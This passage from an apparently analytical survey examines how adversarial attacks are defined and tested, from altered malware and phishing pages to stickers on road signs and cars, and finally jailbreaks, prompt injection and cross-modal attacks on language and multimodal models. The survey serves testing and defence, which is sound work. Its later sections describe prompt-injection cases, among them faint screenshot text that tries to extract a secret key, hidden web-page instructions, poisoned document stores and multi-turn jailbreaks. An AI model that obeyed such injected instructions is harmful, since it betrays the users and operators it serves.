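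A sound recording is a long list of numbers, so the image methods carry over more easily. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that slightly altered a recording so that a speech-to-text model transcribed it as any sentence the attacker chose. But the size of the largest numerical change doesn't determine whether listeners notice it, since a faint hiss that loud music would hide may be obvious in a silent room.

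The attacker may not need a faithful copy either. Gilmer and colleagues describe voice commands that people can't understand but devices obey. They say the device's location determines whether a listener would find a nearly perfect copy much less suspicious than a short burst of noise. If nobody is in the room, neither sound will arouse suspicion.

An altered program has to run, and malicious software also has to keep doing its damage. Carlini and colleagues say that for malware, meeting these requirements matters more than the size of the change. In network traffic, the features must be consistent with one another. Suppose a detector reads three features of a connection: 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 500 bytes per packet. If an attack lowers only the average to 450, the result is traffic that cannot exist. Vassilev and colleagues cite two research teams who found that attacks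 designed for images produced impossible examples of this kind. One team solved this by learning the rules that connect the features, then moving each altered example to a point that obeyed them.

### Changing the features or changing the object

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes changes in feature space from changes in problem space. A feature-space attack edits the model's numerical inputs, while a problem-space attack edits the email, program or other object from which those numbers are computed. The difference is slight for images, whose pixels are the numbers, but large for software, because different programs can share the same features and some combinations of features match no program. An attacker who has calculated the ideal features may therefore be unable to build a program that has them.

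The values altered in the toy spam filter's table were features, and the spammer still has to write an email that produces them. To raise "agenda" by 0.1, the spammer might add the sentence "Are you free to discuss the agenda?" If that sentence also raises "free" by 0.1, the change in "agenda" lowers the score by 0.2 but the change in "free" raises it by 0.3, so the email looks more like spam than before. Pierazzi and colleagues call features that change in this unplanned way side-effect features.

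They replace the single size limit with four constraints that the designer of an attack should state:

- Available transformations: what the attacker can change. In a program this might mean adding code but not removing any.
- Preserved semantics: what the altered object must still do. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so testers run both on a set of tests and compare the results.
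- Plausibility: whether the object looks genuine to someone who inspects it. This often needs a human judge.
- Robustness to preprocessing: whether the change survives ordinary clean-up, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Pierazzi and colleagues then attacked a detector of malicious Android apps by transplanting code from one program into another. In experiments on a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they evaded both the detector and a hardened version of it, taking only a few minutes per app on average. An earlier attack had added items, such as permissions, to an app's manifest, the file that declares what the app contains and needs, while staying within a limit on feature changes. They criticised it because a defender could detect the unused permissions and remove them. A tester who measures only feature distance can therefore count attacks that would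 fail in practice and leave out large edits that would succeed.

### Attackers who don't need an original

Gilmer and colleagues objected more broadly that real attackers often have no reason to stay close to an original input. They sorted attacks by what the attacker has to preserve and looked for a realistic example of each type.

| What the attacker must preserve | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| An input that nobody can tell from the original | None found |
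| The content of a given input | Pirating a boxing match, since viewers will put up with cropping |
| An ordinary appearance | Wearing a disguise past face recognition while guards watch |
| A message or function | Sending spam or malware |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The first row is the closest match to the rules in more than fifty papers on defences. The field often cites security as its motive, but Gilmer and colleagues found no case where an attacker who couldn't make an invisible change would have to give up. An attacker may well prefer a subtle change, though, for example to avoid discovery for longer.

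Gilmer and colleagues supported their argument with an experiment on handwritten digits. The best defence at the time had withstood many attacks within an L∞ budget of 0.3. The researchers ignored this budget and altered only background pixels, by any amount, leaving the digit intact. This reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 0%. They also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model. Half the time, they found an error within six tries.

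An attacker can also succeed without changing the input. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. A model with 95% clean accuracy fails on about one ordinary image in 20, and a model with 85% fails on about one in seven. Many defences against small perturbations lower clean accuracy, which makes this attack easier. Among the framework wordings, CEN-CENELEC's note about "selecting" adversarial examples comes closest to covering the test set attack.

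Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper includes his view. He argued that errors on a standard test set matter less to security than whether an attacker can find and repeat them easily. How much clean accuracy to give up should then depend on how often attackers appear. In one comparison he cited, a defence was worth using only if attackers using a particular method were present at least 7.1% of the time. This seems the better way to frame the choice, although few companies could estimate that percentage with any confidence.

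### What phishers changed

The best-known evidence on real attackers comes from the commercial phishing detector in NIST's taxonomy. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined by hand pages for which the detector's result was uncertain. NIST's figure of 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain pages comes from this paper.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains that a detector of this type compares a screenshot of a page with the genuine pages of known brands. For example, if the page strongly resembles PayPal's but isn't PayPal's, the detector treats it as phishing. It passes pages with only a weak resemblance and sends anything in between to human analysts. A phisher therefore wants to reduce the resemblance the model detects while keeping the page convincing to the victim.

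Dividing the 100 pages by NIST's figure of 4,600 uncertain pages gives about 2%, but that percentage does not show how often phishers try this. Most of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training data, and Apruzzese and colleagues examined only a small subset of the rest. In their conference slides, they put the number of uncertain pages at about 9,000 for July 2022 alone, which doesn't match NIST's figure.

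The sample could also miss the most skilful attackers. If the detector sorts pages as Draganovic and colleagues describe, a page with well-computed noise would get a low score, pass as harmless and never reach the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence that attackers had used gradients, but added that they couldn't prove whether any had. A later review, *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), omits this caveat and reports that none of the pages used an existing adversarial attack. The study by Apruzzese and colleagues firmly supports the more modest conclusion that crude edits were enough to stop a commercial detector from reaching the right answer.

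Draganovic and colleagues showed some of their 126 volunteers pages that had got past such a detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, while most people easily recognised others as phishing. A phisher can change a page only as much as a victim will overlook, and none of the three distances measures that.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a much larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They collected 451,514 real phishing pages and manually reviewed 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that rely on logos, between 35% and 76% of the missed pages had visible differences, such as added text, a recoloured logo or no logo at all. Some of these differences may not have been tricks. For one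 detector, 19% of the missed pages had outdated logos, which it may have missed only because its reference list was incomplete.

The other missed pages had logos that closely resembled the real ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that some attackers may be tuning logos to stay just below the detection threshold, but pages that fell below it by chance would look much the same. When the team made its own altered logos, both visible edits and computed noise seriously weakened the logo-based detectors, so testers have reason to try both. They might also test timing changes, since a page can display its logo only after the detector has taken its screenshot.

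### A contest without a budget

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test with no limit on how far an image can differ from an original. A model has to decide whether an image shows a bird or a bicycle, and an attacker with full access to the model can submit any image. The attacker breaks a defence by finding a single image that a panel of people unanimously labels as one and the model confidently labels as the other.

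The model may abstain when it is unsure. To stop it from abstaining every time, the rules require it to answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary images. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

The panel ensures that the right answer is known, as the budget does in an ordinary test. The test is slow because people have to check every image, so the proposal limits each team to ten attacks a day. It also works best when the answer is obvious, which is why Brown and colleagues chose birds and bicycles, which people can reliably tell apart. The result depends on how many skilled people tried to win the prize, so a second contest could break a model that survived the first.

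### The case for a small budget

Carlini and colleagues accept that small-budget tests are "highly limited" and don't match real threats well, but defend them mainly for their precision. If a vendor claims that a model labels a certain image correctly under every change up to 8/255, a single altered image can disprove the claim, and anyone can check that the image is within the limit. A rotated image that the model mislabels is useful to know about, but it doesn't contradict the claim.

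A search within a budget can also find failures that random testing would miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while someone deliberately looking for it might find it quickly.

They add that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. This is almost a logical necessity for images, because an attacker who can submit any image file can also submit one with faint noise. The argument is weaker for software, where the altered features may not correspond to any working program. A model that withstands small changes can also still fail against other attacks, as the digit defence did completely when backgrounds were altered.

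Goodfellow is an author of all three papers in this dispute, and Gilmer and colleagues say that he and his co-authors originally meant the small-budget test as a toy problem. They hoped that a solution to it would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions trained models directly against the test, and they didn't seem to carry over. A small-budget test can therefore help a tester reject a weak image model, but passing it is poor evidence that a model is strong. A tester assessing a phishing detector could sensibly run the small-budget noise test first, because it is automatic and takes little effort, and then spend most of the remaining time on crops, blurs and missing logos.

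## Physical objects: what survives the camera

An attacker who puts stickers on a road sign controls only part of what is in front of the lens and does not directly edit the image file that the camera produces for the model. Whether the attack works depends on each step between the sign and the car's decision.

### From the object to the decision

Some of an adversarial perturbation is lost when the object is made, before a camera sees it. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a face recogniser by changing the pixels over a face by 1.7 brightness levels on average. Printing and scanning a perturbation added an average error of 22.9 levels, enough to obscure such a small change. Printers also can't reproduce every colour a program can specify.

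Fine patterns blur together with distance, because a sign that fills 200 by 200 pixels at 5 metres fills about 50 by 50 at 20 metres. A sign photographed at an angle appears squashed. The effect of light depends on the pattern. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes pictures that detectors mistake for road signs. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of tests on a sunny day and 47.8% at night, while the false speed limit sign worked in more than 96% in both conditions.

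The camera then adds noise and corrects the colours. For *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), researchers placed an infrared display in front of real signs. Reflections and the camera's white balance made the stop sign's red different from the red in their simulation.

Either software crops and resizes the image and a classifier labels it, or a detector searches the whole scene for signs. The rest of the system combines results from many frames and decides whether to show a warning, brake or do nothing.

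A pixel budget can't describe a physical alteration, because the number of pixels the alteration covers changes with the camera's distance. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two printed bars covered 19% of a sign. Stickers covering the same share of the sign above would take up 7,600 pixels at 5 metres and 475 at 20 metres. Testers can describe the stickers more usefully by their size, colours and position on the object.

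### Averaging over viewing conditions

An attack computed for one photograph often fails on the next. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this through expectation over transformation, which searches for one alteration that works on average across many views. It looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

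Here x is the original object and y is the wrong label the attacker wants. Each t is a transformation that turns the object into an image, for example by rotating it, moving it away and dimming the light. E is the average over transformations drawn at random from a chosen range, T. The first term rewards a pattern that makes the model confident in the wrong label. The second penalises visible change, where d measures the difference between the two images and λ sets its weight.

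At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of views, computes how to change the pattern to do better across them, and adjusts it slightly. Suppose pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 99% from the front and 1% from the side, while pattern B gives it 60% from both. An attacker who considered only the front view would choose A. Across both views, the average logarithm of the probability is about −2.3 for A and −0.5 for B, so B scores higher if the two patterns are equally visible.

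Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change. The range also only approximates the real world, so Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) added photographs of real signs to their simulated views in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. A poor approximation can make an attack look stronger in simulation than it is in practice. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 model car succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the type of model attacked. This was lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes mainly to simulated scenes that didn't match the real ones.

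### Eyeglasses, a turtle and stop signs

Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames for about $0.22 a pair. They optimised each pattern over several photographs of the wearer and favoured smooth, printable colours. Three of the researchers then wore the frames in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with neutral expressions. The team had full knowledge of the two networks it attacked.

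All three wearers avoided recognition in at least 80% of their photographs, though one needed larger frames against one network, which recognised him every time he wore the standard frames.

Impersonating a particular person was harder. One researcher passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of his photographs, but another passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. When the network had to reach a confidence threshold before accepting a match, those rates fell to 48.48% and zero. Glasses that fool the model can therefore fail against a system with a stricter rule for accepting matches.

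Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with patterns meant to make a classifier label them a rifle and an espresso, respectively. They photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and the correct one in two. For the baseball, the figures were 59, 31 and 10. The attack success rate for the baseball is therefore 59% if only "espresso" counts as a success, or 90% if any wrong label does.

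Eykholt and colleagues altered stop signs and ran stationary and drive-by tests on them. In the stationary tests, which they called lab tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car approaching at up to 20 mph and used every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier labeled the stop sign as the speed limit sign they had chosen.

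| Alteration | Classifier's training signs | Lab | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | US | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | US | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white art stickers | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white art stickers | Mostly German | 80% | 87.5% |

The drive-by result was lower for one classifier and higher for the other, so a laboratory score isn't a reliable upper limit. The researchers cropped each image by hand, but a car's software would have to do this automatically. When they cropped less precisely, the art stickers produced the chosen label about 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second. The rates for any wrong label were 90% and 100%.

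Classifiers were also easier to fool than detectors. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed the threat on those grounds. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their attack did fool detectors.

### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported an attack that fooled a commercial car's sign recognition on the road. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS conference in February 2025. They tested four cars on the roof of a parking structure. The cars were from the 2023 and 2024 model years, and all were from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US.

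They rebuilt three published attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs, using two publicly available models to design the stickers. Not every car reads both types of sign, so there were 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign, and they ran each one three times. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

Only two combinations worked, and both hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where researchers had designed each attack on one model and tried it on others. One of the two successful attacks had a success rate of only 18.9% in its original paper, so a weak result on research models doesn't mean a particular car is safe.

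Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for the low overall rate. Three of the four cars stored a sign in memory after detecting it for one second. They then treated it as present until they had driven past the sign, even if the researchers hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could store it, whereas creating a false sign takes only one success.

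Two attacks that each work in 50% of frames can have very different success rates over a whole drive. Suppose a car has five chances to memorise a sign, and the attack's success at each is independent of the others. An attack that hides a sign must work all five times, so it succeeds in 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of drives. An attack that shows a false sign has to work only once, so it succeeds in 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, of drives.

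Measured results showed the same reversal. The detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' attack hid a stop sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. Its average success rate was 56.8%, which Wang and colleagues estimated would fall to 6.6% after allowing for memory. They also compared two attacks from an earlier paper known as SIB. The hiding attack worked about three times as often per frame as the false sign, but with memory the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for the false sign.

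Sign memory probably doesn't fully explain why the cars resisted attacks, since the only car without it resisted all six and the only car fooled by an attack had it.

False signs have since fooled real cars. Ma and colleagues drove two production car models past their pictures ten times per scenario, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. In 97% of runs, the cars showed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning that didn't exist. The researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory between runs so that one success couldn't count several times.

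### From a wrong detection to a wrong action

A single false detection may change a car's dashboard display without making the car brake. In a simulator, Ma and colleagues found that their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while the SIB version never did. The car recognised the SIB sign only at close range, too late to affect its driving.

Other parts of the vehicle can also compensate for an error, and so can the driver. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the full driving system. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), highly alert drivers were better at preventing attacks on the steering of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

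Small errors can also add up to a large effect. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), attackers switched patches on a phone screen to make a test vehicle that was programmed to go straight steer left, straight and right in a planned sequence. The vehicle completed the sequence in both test environments. Scoring single frames would not have shown whether the attackers could control its path.

Even a score based on the vehicle's behaviour depends on which behaviours the test counts. In one simulated drive in *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch raised the collision rate of two driving models from 16.7% to 33.3%. The patch never made either model leave the road or drive the wrong way, so a test that scored only those two failures would have missed the increase in collisions.

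### Stickers, masks, wigs and deepfakes

If a definition requires a small change, as CEN-CENELEC's does, it is unclear whether patterned glasses qualify, just as it is for stickers on a sign. Sharif and colleagues' standard frames covered only about 6.5% of the face image but could change those pixels drastically. A full mask is a large change by any pixel measure. A wig alters much of a photograph but may barely change the face image if the software crops tightly.

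A deepfake may differ greatly from a genuine picture of the attacker but hardly at all from one of the victim, so the size of the difference depends on which picture it is compared with.

Researchers who study physical attacks often ask instead what a person would notice. Sharif and colleagues wanted an attack that neither a bystander nor someone watching the camera feed would recognise as one. Ma and colleagues required people and the model to disagree about what they saw. In their survey of 121 people, 21% took the false sign for a real one, while 90% judged a genuine sign to be real. Only 41% thought the false sign was likely to appear in daily life, so many might find it odd.

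The disagreement rule works well for stickers and patterned glasses. But it excludes a mask or deepfake that also fools people, because the person and the model then make the same mistake, so it is too narrow for choosing which attacks to test. The test framework *FACESEC* includes both pixel changes and worn accessories, as separate types of attack.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that puts a dotted sticker on the camera and leaves the object unchanged. Whether this changes the input depends on whether "input" means the scene or the image.

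### What a physical test must record

A reader needs the following details to interpret a physical test or repeat it:

- The object and the alteration, including size, material, colours and position. The researcher whose glasses failed at the standard size succeeded in 80% of photographs once the frames covered 10% of the image.
- The result for an unaltered object under the same conditions. For *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, the researchers left the display in front of a speed limit sign with its lights off, and both models still read the sign correctly.
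- The camera, its settings, and any cropping or other processing.
- Each distance and angle, with separate results. The photographs in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* go no further than 4.58 metres, which a car at 30 mph covers in about a third of a second. The paper's defence raised correct answers from 6 to 12 out of 16, but that says little about a car that has to read the sign in time to brake.
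- The lighting and the vehicle's speed. Wang and colleagues kept the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux and drove at 5 mph.
- The number of runs, and whether the system's memory was clear before each one. An attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row in one test out of eight. Wang and colleagues estimated that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed.
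- The event that counts as a failure, such as a wrong label in one frame, a missing sign on the dashboard or an unnecessary stop. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a pedestrian from an approaching car and measured how long the detector missed the person, which is more informative than a share of frames but still doesn't show whether a car would have braked.

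## Language-model and multimodal inputs

A system that reads road signs takes in camera images, and each sign has one correct label. A language model may take in a typed question, a screenshot, a voice recording and web pages returned by its search tool, and it may respond with text or with an action such as sending an email. Multimodal models accept more than one type of input, such as text and images. The older definition of an adversarial example assumes an ordinary input, a small change to it and a correct answer that should stay the same, but at least one of these is often missing for language and multimodal models.

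### Inputs without an original

Image tests limit the size of a change because the right answer depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should block. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacking language models isn't making progress, points out that the right response to a jailbreak doesn't depend on the input in this way. The model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb however the request is worded, so the attacker can write the whole prompt from scratch. Measuring its distance from some other prompt would be of little use to the tester.

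Some attacks on language models do have an original input. Vassilev and colleagues describe automated searches, similar to those used to find adversarial image noise, that find text to add before or after a forbidden request. The request is the original input, and the added text is the perturbation. But any limit on the length of the added text would be arbitrary, since a real attacker can add as much as the model accepts.

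The right answer is also harder to define. A request to summarise a contract has thousands of acceptable answers, and "harmful" has no formal definition. According to *Position*, early tests searched replies for certain phrases. If a test counts every reply without an apology as a successful attack, it fails a model that answers with gibberish and passes one that apologises and then gives dangerous instructions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that researchers have no standard definition of a valid jailbreak, which makes it hard to build a shared leaderboard like those for image classifiers.

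*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) distinguishes attacks on classifiers, which cause a wrong output, from jailbreaks, which cause an unsafe one. Accuracy can make an unsafe reply worse, since correct instructions for making a poison are usually more dangerous than incorrect ones. An agent, which is a program that lets a model use tools such as email or a web browser, can fail even when its reply is good. For example, it might summarise a page correctly but also forward the user's messages to a stranger.

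Some attacks are spread across several messages. OWASP describes conversations in which a model refuses a request in the first turn but complies by the tenth, after the user has gradually reframed it. Each message may look harmless by itself, so a test that scores messages one at a time can miss the attack.

### Four cases

It helps to sort attacks by what the attacker changes and what fails.

| Case | What the attacker changes | What fails | Is there an original? |
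|---|---|---|---|
| Changed token | A word, or part of one | A classification | Yes |
| Altered image or sound | Pixels or sound waves, with no readable message | A text answer | Yes |
| Readable words in an image | Text that a person could also read | An answer, a refusal or an action | Sometimes |
| Instructions hidden in a document | A web page, email or file that an agent reads | An action or a reply | Sometimes, but the size of the change hardly matters |

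**A changed token** is the case closest to the toy spam filter. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. In one of OWASP's examples, someone alters a few words to get an offensive message onto a public forum where a large language model filters the posts. OWASP counts this as evasion. The old definition still fits because the model's job here is to sort posts into allowed and blocked.

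An altered image or sound can make a model's written answer worse even if the written question stays the same. *SoundBreak* (2026) examined an attacker who controls only a video's soundtrack and uses gradients to alter it. Three audio-visual models answered questions less reliably with the altered audio. Attacks computed for one model had limited success on the others.

An attacker can put **readable words in an image** without using gradients, because a model that reads text in images can also read a false caption. OWASP gives the example of a helpdesk assistant that reads screenshots. An attacker uploads a screenshot with an instruction in small, faint text to reveal a secret key from the assistant's settings. A limit on pixel changes is a poor guide to this risk, because the model may read both faint lettering, which is a small change by L∞, and bold lettering, which is a large one.

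**Instructions hidden in a document** exploit an underlying weakness of language-model applications identified by Vassilev and colleagues. The model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so it can't reliably tell them apart. The victim is often the user, who made an innocent request. OWASP also describes attacks that stay in a document store until an agent retrieves them in a later session. A tester who clears the store after every conversation would miss these attacks.

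### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) separates jailbreaks from prompt injection by asking who the attacker is and whose restrictions the attack gets around. For example, a travel company might build a booking assistant on another company's model:

- A user gets the assistant to write malware, which the model's maker forbids. This is a jailbreak.
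- A user gets the assistant to discuss politics, which the travel company forbids. This is direct prompt injection.
- A hotel hides text on its web page that makes the assistant recommend it to everyone. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker is a third party who controls something the model reads.

Other documents use the same words differently. OWASP would also call the malware case direct prompt injection, since it treats a jailbreak as prompt injection aimed at a model's safety training. Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompting attack" for attacks by the user, including both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection. They also note that an indirect injection can contain a jailbreak. If a vendor says its assistant blocks 95% of prompt injections, the figure may or may not include jailbreaks, which could make up most of the attacks in the test.

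These terms also overlap with "adversarial example". *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) contrasts attacks on vision and speech, which often rely on changes that people can't perceive, with attacks on language models, which mainly work through meaning and context. This contrast describes typical attacks fairly but isn't a reliable boundary, because a nonsense string found by search can cause a jailbreak and a plain English caption can cause a misclassification.

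### Where the frameworks draw the line

The table shows where each attack most naturally belongs in four of the frameworks. "Injection" means prompt injection.

| Attack | OWASP | CEN-CENELEC | Vassilev and colleagues | AISVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed token that flips a classification | Evasion | Adversarial example or model evasion | Evasion | Adversarial-example hardening |
| Altered image or sound that steers an answer | Evasion, or injection if it carries an instruction | Adversarial example or model evasion | Unclear | Adversarial-example hardening |
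| Instruction written in an image | Injection | Injection | Injection | Arguably hardening |
| Instructions hidden in a document | Indirect injection | Indirect injection | Indirect injection | Arguably hardening, or checks on external data |
| Jailbreak | Direct injection | Probably direct injection | Direct prompting attack | Safety tests, and arguably hardening |

OWASP's distinction between misleading data and manipulative instructions works well for text but less well for images. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker adjusts the pixels of a product photo so that a model responds with toxic language. The photo contains no words and still looks ordinary. The attacker may have used the same gradient methods as in a noise attack, but OWASP treats the example as prompt injection because the pixels act on the model as an instruction. A tester who sees only the photo and the toxic reply can't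 easily tell whether the altered pixels acted as an instruction or as misleading data.

**CEN-CENELEC**'s draft also separates evasion from prompt injection. It classes an injection as direct if the instructions arrive in the input during the interaction, and indirect if they arrive in data that the system processes later. Neither definition has a size condition, and both require the attacker to seek behaviour contrary to the system's intended use.

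In the draft's contents list, the part on evasion has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks, while threats to generative AI have a single heading with no subdivisions. The testing clause has headings for adversarial testing and for composite and red-team testing, but none for prompt injection, so a provider that wants to test for prompt injection will have to decide which heading applies.

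NIST mainly divides AI into predictive AI, such as classifiers, and generative AI, such as chatbots. Its index lists evasion only under predictive AI and prompt injection only under generative AI, so noise added to a picture to make a chatbot misdescribe it has no obvious place. The division isn't strict, though. Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models can do predictive tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and their evasion chapter includes the chatbot attack that used pictures of words built from typed characters.

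AISVS comes closest to a single category. Its chapter "Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance" has a heading, "Adversarial-Example Hardening", that covers inputs designed to cause "misclassification or policy bypass". Models with high-risk functions must be tested against known attacks for their modality, such as perturbations for vision and altered tokens for text. These two examples are sensible, but a tester who took them as a complete list would miss attacks that put written text in an image. Jailbreak tests come under a separate heading and must run on every model update.

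### One category or several

The argument for one category is that in all four cases, someone designs an input to make the system fail, and an attacker can switch to whichever method works. Separate categories can also leave gaps between teams. If one team adds noise to images and counts wrong labels, while another types malicious instructions and counts unsafe replies, both can do their work well without either checking whether the model obeys an instruction in a screenshot.

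The argument for several categories is that the failures need different tests and repairs. A program can compare a classifier's answer with a known label, but a person or another model has to judge whether a reply is unsafe, and a hijacked agent may be detectable only from the log of its actions. OWASP recommends adversarial training among its measures against evasion. It warns that changes to the model alone can't solve prompt injection under current architectures, and relies on limiting the model's permissions and on human oversight.

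A single category can also hide the fact that an attack was never tested, just as a noise-only test can miss a weakness to stickers. A vendor that tested its agent only against token changes might never find out whether the agent follows instructions on a malicious web page.

The second argument seems stronger for reporting and fixing problems, but following it could still leave gaps in testing. Teams can address this by planning the test as a grid of input channels and possible failures, then adding the framework's labels afterwards. That way, they test the altered product photo whether they call it evasion or prompt injection.

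### Attacks through several inputs at once

Vassilev and colleagues report evidence that redundant information across channels doesn't necessarily make a model harder to fool, and that an attack on one channel can succeed even when the others are untouched. Extra channels could still help in some cases. If noise hides a dog in a video's pictures, for example, the model could still hear it barking. Vassilev and colleagues also cite some papers in which multimodal models showed some resilience, but training on several types of clean data doesn't seem to be enough to make a model robust.

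Attackers can also alter several channels together, so that the pictures and the sound support the same false answer. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that defences that only address changes to one channel are unlikely to be robust. Training against every combination may take too much computation, because the number of combinations grows quickly, and text, images, audio and video already give 15 ways to choose which channels to attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe testing the resilience of multimodal models to evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks as an open challenge.

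### The same false answer through three channels

In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) asked models questions about videos and directly compared the effects of suggesting a wrong answer in the text prompt, in synthetic speech added to the soundtrack, or in words on the screen. They chose one wrong answer for each question and counted an attack as successful only if the model gave that answer.

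The table gives results on WorldSense, a set of multiple-choice questions that draw on both sound and pictures. The "no attack" column shows how often the model gave the chosen wrong answer without being attacked.

| Model | No attack | Text prompt | Speech | On-screen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.67% | 76.90% | 60.57% | 73.22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 14.58% | 36.64% | 48.33% | 49.82% |
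| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.53% | 53.82% | 43.41% | 56.72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.03% | 46.56% | 32.18% | 41.01% |

The weakest channel varied by model. In a text-only test, Flash-Lite would rank as the most robust of the four, but both of the other Gemini models did better under the speech attack. The task mattered even more. On MMA-Bench, which asks models to identify objects, the three attacks redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash on at most 2.6% of visual questions. However, the two tests differ in more than subject matter, because the injected message in MMA-Bench named an object instead of stating which option was correct, and the model had 49 labels to choose from.

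Attacks that combined speech and on-screen text were stronger than either alone. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on MMA-Bench's visual questions, speech alone succeeded 24.27% of the time and on-screen text alone 50.34%. When both suggested the same wrong answer, the success rate was 83.13%, more than the two separate rates added together. A tester who measured each channel separately could not have reliably predicted this.

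These attacks were easy to notice because, by default, the researchers doubled the volume of the added speech and repeated it throughout the clip. When they made the speech so quiet that most people couldn't detect it, the success rate on WorldSense rose only from 18.3% to 25.1% for the same Qwen model. A definition that requires a small change might therefore exclude the attacks with the highest success rates. Those attacks still matter to a company that moderates videos, since nobody may be listening. In one test of video moderation, speech that described harmful videos as safe reduced detection by about 18%.

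That last attack is also hard to classify. The speech contains a false statement but no instruction, so OWASP's distinction between data and instructions suggests it is evasion, although the method resembles prompt injection much more than pixel noise.

### The same harmful request in 24 forms

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured unsafe answers, whereas Chen and Ghadiyaram mostly measured wrong ones. Pan, Fu and colleagues converted each of 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, including typed text, words in an image, generated pictures, video, synthetic speech and combinations of these. They gave the resulting 23,328 inputs to 11 models.

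A model that can't understand a spoken request won't answer it harmfully, so it can appear safer than it is. Pan and colleagues therefore checked whether the model could describe each input, and counted harmful answers only among the inputs it understood. If a model understands 40 of 100 spoken requests and answers 20 of those 40 harmfully, its harmful-answer rate is 50% by this method and 20% by the ordinary one. The 50% figure is more useful for predicting what might happen if the model gets better at understanding speech.

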